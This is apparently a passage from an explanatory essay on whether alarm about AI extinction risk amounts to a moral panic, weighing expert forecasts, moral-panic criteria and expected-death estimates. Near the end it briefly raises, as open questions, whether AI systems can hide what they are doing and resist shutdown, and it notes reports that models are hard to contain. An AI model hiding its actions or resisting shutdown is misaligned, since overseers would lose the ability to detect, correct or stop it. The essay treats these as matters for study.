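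*red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research for the claim that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. The gene-splicing scare fits that claim, but the Soviet bomb and the reactors do not. In these few cases, insiders did best on technical questions, such as how soon somebody else could build the technology or which part might break. This is a reason to take AI researchers seriously when they report that models are hard to contain, and to be more careful with their estimates of extinction risk.

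More unusually, the people warning most prominently about AI are still building it. Leaders such as Sam Altman and Amodei have mentioned a chance of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent while their companies continue the work, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. The biologists of 1974 gave up experiments and the engineers of 1976 gave up jobs. The heads of AI companies have given up less, though they may sincerely think that a rival would carry on if they stopped.

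The other claimed difference is that AI already does skilled work. Earlier machines also took over skilled work, including that of compositors and census clerks. Wladawsky-Berger thought concerns about AI and jobs might be "in a class by themselves", but also that the shift could be about as large as earlier ones out of farming and manufacturing. A better argument for a difference is that displaced workers used to move into work that machines couldn't do. If AI learned each new kind of work as quickly and cheaply as people did, past recoveries would be a poor guide to the future. Employment figures don't yet show this happening.

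The evidence is stronger on the pace of improvement. The You On AI Field Guide reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated how fast AI would advance, and that superforecasters gave only a 9.7 percent chance to test results that AI systems later achieved. The superforecasters may or may not have underestimated the risk of extinction too, since a very capable system could still be controllable.

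### Whether it is a moral panic

Goode and Ben-Yehuda list five criteria for a moral panic: concern, hostility towards a culprit, broad agreement, disproportion and volatility. AI clearly meets the criterion of concern, and attention has risen and fallen abruptly enough to count as volatile. Agreement is weaker, because experts are divided and few voters put AI among their main issues. There is some hostility. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. But much of the hostility targets companies and buildings, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

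Luccioni and LaCroix call the alarm an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's model, outside authorities turn on a marginal group. With AI, they argue, the industry's own leaders raise the alarm, and its target is an imagined, almost human version of their software. Both differences are real, but they could equally be reasons to doubt that the term fits. Luccioni and LaCroix also define a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms". By that definition, any warning of an unprecedented disaster would count as a panic until the disaster happened.

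People can also overreact to a real danger. The headline *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) compares the alarm about AI to the reaction to Covid, which killed at least seven million people. Someone can think governments overreacted to Covid without doubting that it was deadly.

To call the present alarm disproportionate, a person would need an estimate of the threat. The two from the 2022 tournament lead to different verdicts. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is $p$, the expected number of deaths per year among eight billion people is

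$$\frac{p \times 8\ \text{billion}}{78}$$

The superforecasters' 0.38 percent extinction risk works out to about 390,000 expected deaths a year, a third of the number who die on the world's roads. The experts' 3 percent works out to about 3 million, two and a half times the number of road deaths. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would make both figures larger, and it gives the same weight to a remote chance of everyone dying as to deaths that are certain. Even the lower figure would justify a good deal of concern.

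Waiting will not settle which estimate is better. Mueller notes that if humanity survives the next ten years, people who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can say they were 90 percent right. If a reader now considers a 10 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk equally likely to be the correct estimate, then after ten safe years she should still give the higher one about a 47 percent chance of being correct. She would learn more by finding out whether AI systems can plan over long periods, hide what they are doing and resist shutdown, and whether developers can reliably detect and stop such behavior.

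She would also need to know which policy the alarm is meant to justify. Independent audits cost little compared with what the companies spend, and would be worth having even if the risk is as low as the superforecasters estimate. A permanent ban on superintelligence would mean giving up any medical and scientific advances such systems might produce, so its supporters need a higher estimate of the risk, or good evidence that milder measures would fail.
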